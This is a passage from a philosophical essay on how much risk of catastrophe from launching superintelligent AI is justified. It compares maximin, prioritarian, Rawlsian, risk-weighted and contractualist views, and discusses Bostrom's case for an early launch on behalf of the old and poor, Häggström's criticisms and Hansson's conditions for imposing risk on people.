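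Extinction satisfies the third condition, since few outcomes are harder to accept. But stopping AI may not prevent such outcomes, because engineered pandemics and nuclear war would still be possible. If either could end in extinction, the worst outcome of stopping AI is as bad as the worst outcome of building it. Maximin then gives no reason to prefer one to the other, even if building AI would make extinction much more or much less likely. For a very ill person, the worst outcome is death either way, though it would come slightly later if AI were stopped.

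Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, lists among the main criticisms of the strong precautionary principle that its supporters attend to one kind of worst case and neglect the fact that every policy carries some risk of harm. Gardiner's requirement of realism helps only if the threats on one side are realistic and those on the other are not. It also reintroduces the probabilities that the first condition sets aside. Someone has to decide whether a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction is realistic, which means setting a probability threshold. A tiny increase in probability across that threshold then takes the danger from counting for nothing to outweighing any benefit.

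Other critics doubt that a single principle can cover all reasonable caution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's rule does. Martin Peterson proved that some precise versions of the precautionary principle conflict with other criteria of rational choice. Defenders replied that his results did not cover deep uncertainty, where people have no usable probabilities, but *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends them to that case. Gardiner's conditions therefore support caution about AI mainly for people who already have a decent life, and only if stopping would keep them safe.

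### Is one AI project part of the basic structure?

Rawls also answered objections like Harsanyi's by saying that the difference principle is a macro principle, not a micro one. He meant it for what he called the basic structure of society: the constitution, the legal forms of property, the organisation of the economy and the other major institutions that shape people's lives. (He proposed a separate principle of saving for obligations to later generations.) A doctor deciding whom to treat, or a company deciding what to build, does not normally have to apply the difference principle directly.

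Gabriel (2022) argues in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* that AI now shapes the basic structure of society. Courts use risk scores when deciding on bail and parole, governments use algorithms to decide who gets welfare, and banks use them to decide who gets a loan. Gabriel argues that Rawls's principles should apply because these systems profoundly affect people's chances in life and because, without regulation, their many separate decisions could build up inequalities that leave some people too badly off to give meaningful consent to the institutions around them.

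On Gabriel's reading, a technology that makes the most disadvantaged people worse off in absolute terms is unjust, whatever its other benefits. The difference principle goes further and requires AI systems to make the worst off as well off as any alternative design could. Letting companies build whatever they like and having governments redistribute the money later is not enough, because a badly designed system can damage people's standing and self-respect in ways that money cannot repair.

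Comparing the AI with alternative designs can lower the acceptable risk. The 68% limit comes from comparing building the AI with never building it. If a delay for safety work would greatly reduce the danger and do little harm to the poor, the difference principle rules out launching now, even at a risk far below 68%. However, Gabriel's examples are systems whose effects on the poor we can observe, so they do not show whether a chance of future disaster makes the poor worse off today or only if the disaster happens.

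The argument is also weaker for an AI project than for a welfare algorithm because scholars disagree about whether private companies belong to the basic structure. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* explains that some scholars include only institutions with legal power to coerce people, while others judge by how deeply an institution affects people's lives. On the first view, the difference principle would cover a government's licensing rules for AI but not a company's decision to train a model. Gabriel replies in part that activities outside the basic structure must still be compatible with just institutions.

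*Towards Just AI Systems* shows that applying the principle to one decision at a time can leave everyone worse off. In its example, a committee makes two decisions that affect two students. Each time, it can give both students 2 units or choose an unequal option. The unequal option gives the first student 2 units and the second 5 in the first decision, and 6 and 2 in the second decision. Neither unequal option helps the student who gets less, so a committee that allows only inequalities that help the worse off rejects both. The students end up with 4 units each, but they would have had 8 and 7 if the committee had accepted both inequalities.

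By the same reasoning, a society could let one AI project favour the rich if its taxes and later projects did more for the poor. A rule that forbade every project with unequal benefits could leave the poor worse off. But the example works because the second decision makes up for the first. Nobody can compensate people who have died, and after extinction there are no later decisions. Rawls's distinction between macro and micro therefore gives little reason to exempt a project that could destroy every institution in the society, even if it begins as one company's decision. The difference principle would still apply most naturally to the rules for such projects: who may approve them, what safety work they must include and who shares in the profits.

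### From caution behind the veil to priority for the poor

Harsanyi also used a veil of ignorance, but reached utilitarianism, in an argument separate from his aggregation theorem. He supposed that people behind the veil have an equal chance of being anyone and know how good each person's life would be for that person. If they maximise their expected utility, they choose the society with the highest average utility. Rawls denied that they could assign such probabilities, so he had them use maximin. Buchak's *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017) keeps Harsanyi's equal chances but replaces expected utility maximisation with a different rule.

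Buchak's rule, risk-weighted expected utility, lets people give extra weight to worse outcomes. Imagine someone with a safe job worth 4 who could join a start-up. The start-up would be worth 1 with a probability of 20%, 4 with a probability of 50%, 6 with a probability of 29% and 7 with a probability of 1%. Its expected utility is 4.01, slightly better than the safe job. To apply Buchak's rule, the person starts from the guaranteed 1 and then adds the possible improvements. There is an 80% chance of at least 3 more units, a 30% chance of at least another 2, and a 1% chance of 1 more. A cautious person might square these chances, which gives

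1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.1.

That person keeps the safe job. Someone who gave no weight to any improvement that wasn't certain would be following maximin, and would value the start-up at 1. Buchak thinks a wide range of attitudes between these extremes is reasonable, though someone who never left home for fear of a road accident would be unreasonable.

Since reasonable people differ in their attitudes to risk, Buchak needs a way to choose one attitude for everyone. Suppose an acquaintance's shoulder hurts, and the cause is equally likely to be a spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and help a pulled muscle a little. Buchak argues that you should use ice if you don't know how your acquaintance feels about risk, even if you would use heat on yourself. More generally, she thinks that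 when we choose for others, we should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude unless we know they feel differently.

People behind the veil are choosing for everyone, so they should be cautious about ending up in a bad position. Because they have an equal chance of being anyone, this caution gives extra weight to the people who are worse off. Squaring the one-half chance of being rich gives the same weights as Buchak's ranking rule, three quarters for the poor and one quarter for the rich, so today's society scores 25 + ¼ × (81 − 25) = 39. Unlike Rawls's principles, these weights allow a small loss to the poor if the rich gain enough.

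Buchak's 2017 argument covers only societies whose outcomes are certain. The most direct way to extend it to the AI gamble is to treat the two kinds of uncertainty as one lottery, in which a person could be poor or rich and could live through success or catastrophe. If the poor would gain, the catastrophe is deep and success has a probability of q, the lottery has the same score as today's society when

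4 + 5((1 + q)/2)² + 35q² + 37(q/2)² = 39.

The solution is q ≈ 83%, so the break-even risk is about 17%. The table below compares this approach with the other rules.

| Who gains | Catastrophe | Utilitarian | Maximin over outcomes | Expected position of the poor | Squared chances behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | Mild | 42% | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| Poor | Mild | 42% | 0% | 68% | 45% |
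| Rich | Deep | 17% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Poor | Deep | 17% | 0% | 47.5% | 17% |

Squaring makes people more cautious about both the catastrophe and being poor. If the rich gain, both kinds of caution lower the limit. If the poor gain, caution about being poor raises it instead, and with the deep catastrophe the two effects almost cancel out. When everyone is alike, only caution about the catastrophe affects the limit. In Jones's one-off decision with γ = 2, squaring the chances lowers the break-even risk from 29% to about 16% if AI halves mortality, and from 4.9% to about 2.5% if it brings only fast growth. The square is just an illustration. Buchak does not say exactly how cautious a reasonable person can be, and the limits depend on that.

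The single lottery can also conflict with the priorities it is meant to serve. Nebel, in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, objects that Buchak's use of the veil leads to choices that everyone affected would reject and that guarantee a worse distribution. Suppose that under one policy, a coin toss leaves two people either both at 10 or both at 50. Under a second policy, it leaves them either at 7 and 18 or both at 49. If the worse-off person gets a weight of three quarters and the better-off person one quarter, the second policy is worse however the coin lands, because 9.75 is less than 10 and 49 is less than 50. But when the policies are evaluated as single lotteries behind the veil, the second scores 20.9 and the first scores 20. A planner can avoid this by weighting people within each outcome and then averaging over outcomes. The limit in the last row of the table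 then rises to 30%, and the extra caution about catastrophe disappears.

In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman (2025) objects to the equal chances. To use them, people behind the veil must know how many people would end up in each social class under every principle they consider. Those numbers depend on wages, technology, tastes and much else that nobody can predict. Weithman adds that Rawls had a moral reason to hide such facts, which is that the first principles of justice should rest on people's nature as moral persons and not on the accidents of one society. The objection is strong against using Buchak's rule for the whole basic structure, but weaker against using it for a single gamble, where analysts can at least estimate the size of each group. Weithman allows that the rule may suit some narrower questions.

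If people behind the veil don't know the odds, they might be averse to not knowing them. Stefánsson (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that this attitude supports a form of egalitarianism with a different structure from Buchak's view. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak replies that caution about bad outcomes is a better foundation for both the difference principle and the precautionary principle. The dispute matters for AI because better estimates of the danger would reduce aversion to unknown odds, but someone who is cautious about bad outcomes would stay cautious even if the estimates were exact.

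### What people choose for an AI assistant

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested how people choose behind a veil, in five studies with 2,508 people recruited online. Each participant joined a group of four to harvest trees from fields that ranged from sparse to dense, and earned more money for a bigger harvest. The other three members were bots, although participants in four of the studies thought they were human. An AI assistant would also harvest trees, and the participant chose whether its principle would be to help the players in the worst fields or to collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players in the best fields. Some participants chose before they knew their own field and others afterwards.

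| Study | What was different | People recruited | Odds of choosing to help the worst off, behind the veil compared with knowing one's field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version | 239 | 9.3 times as high |
| 2 | Larger repeat | 890 | 2.6 times as high |
| 3 | Playable harvesting game | 891 | 2.2 times as high |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were bots | 253 | 4.5 times as high |
| 5 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | 235 | No significant difference |

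After the harvest, the researchers gave participants a new field and asked them to choose again. Some now had a selfish reason to stop helping the worst off. In the second study, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil still chose to help the worst off, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. When the largest total harvest no longer suited the participants who had first chosen it, 29% of those who had been behind the veil and 33% of the others chose it again.

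The researchers also asked people to explain their choices. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. This gives little support to the idea that people prioritize the worst off because they fear being badly off themselves, the motive that Rawls's maximin argument and Buchak's both rely on. But people gave their explanations after choosing, which weakens the evidence for fairness. Many also chose to help the worst off in the fourth study, even though they knew that the others were bots and there was nobody to be fair to.

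We can learn little about catastrophe from these results. The AI could only add trees, so nobody risked losing anything, and the largest harvesting bonus was £1.50. A participant who helped the worst off could have been following the difference principle, ordinary priority to the worse off or maximin, because the three differ over this kind of choice only when outcomes are uncertain or the trade-offs are steeper. Participants could also choose between only two principles. Weidinger and colleagues note that earlier experimenters found support for mixed principles, which guarantee everyone a minimum and then maximise the total. In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the researchers said that results might change with other uses of AI and in other cultures. To learn how much danger people would accept behind the veil, an experimenter would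 have to give the AI some chance of destroying every field.

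## Who are the worst off, and do they gain from faster AI?

In the society of rich and poor, we assumed who was worst off and what AI would do for them, but both are open to dispute in the real world. Bostrom argues that priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch of superintelligence than a neutral calculation would, because people who are old, sick or poor have the most to gain from getting it sooner. Whether this argument succeeds depends on how we measure disadvantage and who would receive the benefits.

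### Less to lose and less time to wait

The argument has four premises. Bostrom argues for the first two, supposes the third for the sake of argument, and takes the fourth for granted.

1. People who are badly off lose less than others if a launch kills everyone, and gain more if it succeeds.
2. Old and sick people can't wait for a safer launch, because many of them would die first.
3. A gain or loss counts for more when it falls on someone who is worse off.
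4. If the launch succeeds, its benefits reach the people who are badly off now.

If all four hold, a prioritarian should launch earlier than a utilitarian who also counts only people alive today.

The first premise matters most when success would bring only a modest gain. Suppose AI would add 20 years to everyone's life. Someone with 60 years left then has a higher life expectancy with AI only if the risk of universal death is below 20/(20 + 60), or 25%. For someone with ten years left, the limit is 67%. A poor quality of life also raises the limit. For someone with 40 years left, it would be 33%. But if their life is only half as good as it would be after success, they could lose the equivalent of 20 good years or gain 40, so their limit is 67%.

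If success would bring 1,400 more years of life, the limits on acceptable risk are 99% for the person with ten years left and 96% for the person with 60. Old and young people then hardly disagree about whether to launch, but they may still disagree about when. At a constant death rate, someone who can expect ten more years has a 39% chance of dying during a five-year delay for safety work, compared with 8% for someone who can expect 60 more.

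In a note, Bostrom describes how a society might neglect the first person's interests indefinitely. If the people who control the launch are always fairly young and healthy, it may suit them to wait for decades. By then, other fairly young and healthy people will have replaced them and may have reason to wait too. Bostrom thinks competition between developers would probably prevent this, but he worries more about it if a single government or international body were in control.

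Bostrom points out that life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years higher in the richest countries than in the poorest. The gap is much narrower when we compare the average years remaining to people already alive, because poor countries have younger populations, but poor people can still expect to die somewhat sooner on average. This is a weak reason for haste, since the difference is small and there could still be hundreds of millions of poor young people who have many years left and would do better to wait.

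### Four ways to count a lifespan

Bostrom considers four ways the length of a life could make someone better or worse off. The table compares them for a 75-year-old who can expect to live to 87 and a 15-year-old who can expect to live to 90. With square-root priority, a small benefit counts for more when it goes to the person with the lower number.

| What counts as an advantage | 75-year-old | 15-year-old | Whose benefit counts for more | Effect on the best launch date, according to Bostrom |
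|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years left | 12 | 75 | The older person's, 2.5 times as much | Earlier |
| Years already lived | 75 | 15 | The younger person's, 2.2 times as much | Pulls towards later |
| Total years | 87 | 90 | The older person's, by 2% | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
| A "full cup" of about 70 years | 70 | 67 | The younger person's, by 2% | Much later |

The 67 in the last row allows for the chance that the 15-year-old will die before 70.

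One way to identify the worst off is to count the years each person has left, which fits the thought that it is unfortunate to be close to death. By this measure, a healthy 95-year-old with three years left is worse off than a ten-year-old who will die at 20. Few people would agree, and anyone who measures well-being over a whole life must conclude that the ten-year-old is worse off.

Bostrom uses a case about two patients to reject counting the years already lived. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have the same genetic condition, which will kill each of them at 30. A single dose of a treatment would let one of them live to 50. If years already lived were what mattered, the 10-year-old would have the stronger claim. Bostrom thinks their claims are equal or, if anything, that the 20-year-old's is stronger. Counting total years of life makes their claims equal, because each patient would live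 to 30 without the treatment and to 50 with it.

Total years is also the measure that best fits whole-life prioritarianism, but it gives old people little extra weight. If life expectancy in rich countries keeps rising as it has recently, the people with the shortest expected total lifespans are those now aged about 80, because younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress and centenarians have already lived longer than most newborns will. In poor countries, many infants die, so newborns can also expect short lives. Bostrom accepts that the overall effect there is unclear without detailed calculations.

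Counting total years of life would favour the old much more if a cure for ageing were coming even without superintelligence. If the cure arrived in 30 years, people who lived to see it might reach 200, while those who died before then would have had ordinary lifespans and be far worse off. Bostrom infers that a prioritarian would then have more reason to hurry on behalf of those who would miss the cure. But everyone else would have more to lose in a catastrophe and more time to wait for a safer launch.

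### Children who die in a catastrophe

None of the weights in the table reflects how badly off people would be after a catastrophe. A 75-year-old who dies at launch has had 75 years of life, but a 15-year-old who dies then has had one of the shortest lives in the society. An ex post prioritarian gives great weight to the 15-year-old's loss, even though the 15-year-old had slightly better prospects beforehand.

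Suppose half the population is 75 and the other half is 15. Launching now carries a 60% risk of killing everyone, and success gives each person another 1,400 years. The alternative is to wait 12 years for a safer system, by which time the older half will have died at 87. A utilitarian who counts years of life expects 635 for each older person and 575 for each younger one if the launch is now, or 1,210 for a pair. If waiting lowers the risk to q, the pair can expect

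87 + 1,427 − 1,400q

years. This is more than 1,210 if q is below 22%. The next table gives the level to which the risk must fall before each planner would wait, including the case where only one person in ten is 75.

| Planner | Half are aged 75 | One in ten is aged 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 22% | 57% |
| Ex post, square root | 28% | 59% |
| Ex post, stronger priority (η = 1) | 43% | 66% |
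| Fleurbaey's criterion, square root | Would not wait even for zero risk | 54% |
| Ex ante, square root | Would not wait even for zero risk | 55% |

Bostrom's conclusion holds for the ex ante planner, for whom waiting leaves the old with 87 years instead of an expected 635. Fleurbaey's planner also launches early, because a world where some people live to 87 and others to 1,427 is extremely unequal. But ex post priority favours waiting, because the old people who miss the launch have still had long lives by today's standards, and dying at 15 is by far the worst outcome.

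The right-hand column is closer to the age structure of a real country. In that column, the square-root planners differ by only a few percentage points, and all of them would wait for a modest improvement in safety. The planner with the stronger ex post priority would wait even if the risk rose to 66%, because waiting guarantees the young another 12 years. The example leaves out everyone between the two ages and any young people who would die during the wait, so the exact percentages mean little. Still, it suggests that the number of people close to death affects the timing more than moderate priority does.

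### Is seventy years enough?

On the full-cup view, dying before about 70 is bad, but living much longer than that brings little further benefit. Bostrom agrees that this would favour a significantly later launch. The view makes success less valuable, because most of the extra centuries of life would add little. It also treats the young as worse off than the old, who have already had their 70 years, and implies that nearly all of the possible loss would fall on the young.

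This last effect is the largest. In the example, the 15-year-old would lose 52 of the years that count in a catastrophe now, and could gain only three from success. If only years mattered, the break-even risk for the 15-year-old would be 3/(3 + 52), or about 5%, compared with 95% when all 1,400 years count. The 75-year-old would have no years that count to gain or lose. The promise of a very long life could not justify a higher risk, though a large improvement in the quality of life still could.

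Bostrom thinks the full-cup view is attractive mainly because old age today so often brings illness, pain, loneliness and the loss of independence. People who see little value in living from 80 to 90 like that might feel differently if they could be healthy and vigorous and still have their friends and family around them. He cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. Their surrogate decision-makers underestimated this reluctance, and patients who were still alive a year later were even less willing to give up time for better health.

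These are good reasons to reject the full-cup view. If old people value their remaining time even when they are ill, it is hard to believe that healthy years after 70 would be worth almost nothing. One participant in the online discussion of the paper pointed out that some people may not want to live for centuries, but that doesn't mean they want to die at 70.

However, these reasons don't refute the fair-innings view, a related view in health ethics that John Harris and Alan Williams discussed in the 1980s and 1990s. On this view, someone who dies before reaching a normal lifespan has missed out on a fair share of life, so people who would otherwise fall short should have priority for health care. A supporter can accept that a year of life is worth as much to a 90-year-old as to a teenager and still think the teenager has the stronger claim to it. The hospital patients were choosing between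 time and health in their own lives, and nobody asked them whether they should have priority over a young patient.

The fair-innings view could favour delay or haste, depending on what counts as a normal lifespan. If the norm is today's, old people have already had their share, and priority goes to the young, who have the most to lose from a dangerous launch. Unlike the full-cup view, the fair-innings view still counts extra years for the old as gains. Bostrom points out that if people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably rise to match. Then a 75-year-old who died just before a successful launch would have missed most of a fair share, which is a reason to hurry. But people will live that long only if the launch succeeds, so a planner who uses the higher norm to justify a risky launch is comparing old people with people who may never exist or never live that long.

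### Would the benefits reach them?

Bostrom sets aside the question of which people and countries would gain most. He mentions that citizens of the country that leads AI development might benefit more, and that those who take part in a successful launch might gain disproportionate profits. In his models, he assumes that everyone's death rate falls as soon as the launch succeeds.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, smith sfu ca, asked why anyone should expect this. Rich people might keep the treatments for themselves, governments might exclude other countries, and new therapies might spread slowly. In the commenter's extreme example, only 3,000 billionaires live for 1,400 years. That would raise the average remaining life expectancy of everyone alive by about four hours, and a launch risk of more than about 0.001% would cancel the gain.

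Bostrom's argument does better in less extreme cases. Suppose a poor person has 40 years left and a one-in-ten chance of getting the treatment if AI succeeds. The possible gain of 1,360 years is so large that their life expectancy rises at any risk below 77%. With a one-in-a-hundred chance, the limit falls to 25%. But Bostrom said in the discussion that he chose the figure of 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, as an illustration. If the treatment adds only 20 years, the person with a one-in-ten chance should refuse any risk above 5%.

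Delayed benefits are a particular problem for an argument based on urgency. Suppose AI adds 20 years to the life of anyone who gets the treatment, but the treatment takes 20 years to reach poor people. Someone who can expect to live ten more years has only a 14% chance of surviving until then, and the highest risk of catastrophe they could accept without lowering their life expectancy falls from 67% to 21%. For someone who can expect to live 40 more years, it falls from 33% to 23%. The person with less time left would now accept slightly less risk than the other, because they would face the full risk at launch and probably die before the treatment reached them.

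Such delays have happened before. Effective drug combinations for HIV became available in rich countries in 1996, but a decade later most Africans who needed them still could not get them. Bostrom himself expects that AI systems just short of superintelligence would not reduce death rates quickly, because many new treatments need long clinical trials and then time to reach people worldwide. Superintelligence might design better drugs and speed up the trials, but hospitals, supply chains and governments would still have to deliver the drugs.

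As with medicine, poor people have more to gain from abundance only if they get a share of it. Households that own no assets that earn returns from AI could lose their wages even if the launch goes well. If the gains go only to the rich, priority to the worse off supports more caution, as it did in the example of the society of rich and poor.

Some outcomes could leave the poor worse off than they are today even if nobody dies. Another participant in the discussion of Bostrom's paper objected that it compares ordinary life, long life and death, but leaves out permanent servitude. If a few people controlled the AI, everyone else might have no way to resist them. Other commenters replied that machines would remove the economic reason for forced labour, and that merely selfish rulers might help the poor if it required almost no sacrifice. Neither reply addresses the case of a ruler who enjoys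 dominating the poor. A prioritarian would give great weight to lives in servitude, but the calculations based on years of life don't count them as a loss.

### What people want besides more years

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom for counting only people alive today and for measuring their well-being while ignoring most of their preferences. He thinks most ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, and would not accept even 1%. He considers it paternalistic to launch AI anyway on the ground that people are confused about their own interests. He also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent.

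Häggström reports no survey, so we don't know how old, sick and poor people would answer. Their answers matter for priority because the argument for haste is offered on their behalf. Bostrom notes that what people say they want could differ from what is best for them individually. For example, an old person might prefer a later launch for the sake of a grandchild. He thinks such feelings roughly cancel out across the population, because younger people also care about their parents and grandparents. If the old get priority, however, these feelings slightly favour a later launch, because old people's concerns get extra weight and the people they care about are on average younger than they are.

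In the online discussion, Bostrom replied to several objections like Häggström's. He said he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but it could be one component of a more plausible view, so it was worth studying separately. When a critic complained that the surgery analogy leaves out what the patient wants, he answered that a patient can make the final decision and still benefit from an analysis of the risks. He accepted that a preference for the world not to end would need its own analysis, which he had left for possible future work.

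Häggström anticipated the first reply and thinks it is too easy. In his view, a researcher who chooses to publish the case for haste and leaves the other half for later is responsible for how policymakers use it. This is a fair criticism of the paper's likely influence, but it doesn't show that the calculations are wrong. The reply about the patient is weaker for the worst off than for anyone else, because poor and very sick people have the least say over when a company or government launches an AI system.

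### Safer ways to help the same people

An early launch is worth its extra risk only if the worst off could not get similar benefits in a safer way. Bostrom agrees that a medical breakthrough without superintelligence, whether from ordinary research or specialised AI, could change the best launch date considerably. Suppose we became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years. Most people alive today could then expect to live another 50 years, and society could use the time to make AI much safer. By Bostrom's estimate, a 50-year wait would then lead to fewer deaths than a ten-year wait does now.

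In one version of his model, death rates fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old once superintelligence is ready but before anyone launches it. This makes the best pause longer, but not dramatically, for two reasons. Researchers in the model make most of their safety progress soon after they have the finished system to study, and the 3% discount rate makes the planner impatient even when few people are dying. At a 1.5% rate, the planner waits much longer if the initial danger is high.

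A commenter complained that Bostrom estimates how much such a breakthrough would matter but never how likely it is, even though his main results assume that without superintelligence people would keep dying at today's rates. Bostrom's reply gave no probability. He said that progress in longevity medicine had been slow, that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and that expensive treatments would be hard to spread worldwide. He saw the chance of help from weaker AI as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible. His point about cost applies equally to treatments a superintelligence might invent, unless they were very cheap.

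Much of what poor people could gain doesn't depend on new inventions. The countries where people live longest got there with medicine, sanitation and incomes that already exist. Life expectancy at birth is more than 25 years higher in the richest countries than in the poorest, a larger gap than the 20 years that AI adds in Bostrom's modest case. Aid that closed even part of this gap would help some of the worst-off people in the world, including infants who would otherwise die, and would carry no risk of extinction.

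Supporters of an early launch could answer that rich countries have had decades to close the gap and haven't, while superintelligence might make help so cheap that providing it would require little generosity. That is possible, but if governments won't pay for inexpensive treatments now, they may not share new ones promptly either. Direct aid also does little for a 75-year-old in a rich country who is dying of an incurable disease. Such people have the strongest case for speed, and whether they count as the worst off depends on whether we consider their remaining time or their whole lives.

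## May a risk be imposed on people who will not share the gains?

In the society of rich and poor, a prioritarian planner who adds square roots would let the poor face up to a 50% risk of the mild catastrophe to raise the rich from 81 to 100. If success raised the rich to 400 instead, the limit would be 92%, though the poor would still gain nothing. Many people would object however the planner weighted the gains, because the poor would face a danger for other people's benefit without being asked.

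A complaint of this kind made the news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic after three years of research there and at its rival OpenAI. Coxon accuses both companies of "gambling with our lives" in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. The article also quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%.

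Hubinger estimates the size of the danger, and a utilitarian can put that estimate straight into the break-even formula. Coxon also objects that the companies are taking the risk with other people's lives. Volunteers who took a 10% risk of death to test a drug on themselves would each face as much danger as Hubinger describes, but nobody could accuse them of gambling with our lives. Cutting the risk from AI to 1% would make Coxon's complaint less serious, but the companies would still be imposing that risk on others.

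### One complaint at a time

According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is wrong if some affected individual could reasonably reject any principle allowing it. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) describes two limits on what counts as reasonable. People can object only on their own behalf, so many small complaints never add up to a large one. Nobody can reasonably reject a principle if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

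Suppose we could spare ten million people some slight discomfort by killing a man called Bob. A utilitarian and a prioritarian would both have to approve if enough people were uncomfortable. A contractualist would not, because they compare Bob's death with each person's discomfort separately, and no one else has as strong a complaint as Bob.

The number of people can still matter when their complaints are similar. Scanlon thinks we should save two people rather than one, because otherwise the second person's life would make no difference to our decision. Some philosophers go further and allow limited aggregation, which means adding up smaller complaints if they are strong enough to be relevant to the largest one. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, gives the example of saving ten people from quadriplegia instead of one person from death. But no number of late passengers could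 justify letting a train run over a man on the track.

Contractualists disagree about how to weigh risks. Endörfer discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path and never flies. He and ten million others like him each have a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of being severely injured by falling aircraft parts. Ex ante contractualists discount each person's complaint by the probability of the harm. Jeb's tiny chance of injury then matters less than a passenger's certain loss of air travel, so they permit flying. The philosopher Johann Frick defends this approach. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, recounts his example of a mass vaccination programme that improves everyone's prospects, although the vaccine will almost certainly do serious harm to a few of them.

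Ex post contractualists consider the harm that someone will suffer, even if nobody can yet say who. Sophia Reibetanz argues that this person's complaint should have the full weight of the harm. About ten people like Jeb will be injured, and on her view each of their complaints outweighs any passenger's. Michael Otsuka discounts the complaint by the chance that at least one person will suffer the harm. For the ten million people under flight paths, that chance is above 99.99%, so the discount makes almost no difference. Prioritarians also divide into ex ante and ex post camps, but they add up weighted well-being, while contractualists compare complaints one by one.

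### A billion people at one in a million

Suppose an AI system would give each of a billion people a benefit worth $50 and a one-in-a-million risk of death. If a life is worth $10 million, the figure Jones takes from American regulators, the risk is as bad for each person as losing $10. The system therefore improves everyone's prospects by $40, so an ex ante contractualist permits it.

The ex post verdict depends on whether people would die separately or together. If their risks are independent, about 1,000 people will die, and each has a far stronger complaint than anyone who would lose $50. An ex post contractualist therefore forbids the system. If a single failure would kill everyone at once, the expected number of deaths is still 1,000, but the chance that anyone dies is only one in a million. Endörfer thinks a harm counts in full only if it is almost certain that someone will suffer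 it, and can be discounted otherwise. On his version, an ex post contractualist could forbid the 1,000 separate deaths but permit a one-in-a-million risk of killing a billion people. Zameska instead describes ex post contractualists as counting the full outcome however unlikely it is, in which case they would forbid both.

If half of the people no longer receive the benefit, those 500 million are each worse off by $10, while each user is still better off by $40. An ex ante contractualist compares one person from each group and permits the system because $40 is more than $10. A utilitarian adds up all the gains and losses and also permits it, since the two groups are the same size. The next table varies the number of users and the size of the benefit, with all billion people still facing the risk. The last column assumes that their risks are independent.

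| Users | Benefit to each | Total gain minus total risk | Ex ante contractualist | Ex post contractualist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $50 | +$40 billion | Permits | Forbids |
| 500 million | $50 | +$15 billion | Permits | Forbids |
| 1 million | $50 | −$10 billion | Permits | Forbids |
| 999 million | $15 | +$5 billion | Forbids | Forbids |

In the third row, a million people gain and 999 million face a danger with no benefit. The ex ante contractualist still permits the system, because no single outsider loses as much as a single user gains. In the last row, the million outsiders can block a system that is good for everyone else, because each outsider loses $10 and each user gains only $5. Comparing complaints one by one protects a small group whose members each have a lot at stake, but it can leave a large group exposed if each member's risk is small.

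*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) describes a case like the one in the third row. Gas is leaking in a chemical factory. A repairman could stop the leak but would have a 90% chance of dying, or the factory could release the gas and give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Releasing the gas means ten expected deaths instead of 0.9. Hansson thinks a rational decision-maker could still refuse to send the repairman, to avoid treating one person so unfairly. With AI, however, most of humanity could face the smaller individual risks.

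### Hansson's fair system

Hansson starts from a right that other considerations can override, the right not to have other people put us at risk. He then looks for the conditions that override it, by testing five rules:

1. Someone may face a risk if it brings a greater benefit to anybody.
2. Someone may face a risk only if it brings a greater benefit to that person.
3. As in the second rule, or if several people face the same risk under an arrangement that benefits the person overall.
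4. Someone may face a risk only as part of a social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.
5. The system must also be fair.

The first rule allows a factory owner to endanger the neighbours for profit. The second would let anyone stop strangers from driving, because the strangers' journeys don't benefit the people they might hit. The third allows driving, since drivers put one another at risk and all gain from being free to drive. It doesn't cover someone who lives near one factory and uses only the products of another, but the fourth does, because it allows exchanges of different risks and benefits. Hansson adds a fairness requirement because the fourth rule would permit a society where a protected upper class gets most of the benefits of dangerous work and the workers are only slightly better off than they would be outside society.

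Suppose a woman in a village with no electricity can expect to live another 40 years, and a company in another country launches an AI that has a 10% chance of killing everyone. If she gets nothing when it succeeds, the launch reduces her life expectancy by four years and breaks Hansson's rule. To benefit her on balance, success would have to give her at least 4.4 more years, or an equally valuable improvement in her life. If she got five more years and the company's customers got a thousand, she would gain on balance but could still complain that her share was unfair.

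The company might reply that the relevant system includes much more than AI. The woman may benefit from vaccines and crops that other people took risks to develop, and these could be worth more to her than four years of life. But she would have the vaccines and crops without the AI. Hansson doesn't specify what to compare the system with, and if the alternative is life outside society, almost any new danger would pass the test of advantage. A more demanding test would compare it with the same society without the AI, or with a safer version of the AI. Endörfer cites Yunmeng Cai's argument that people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit is available at lower risk.

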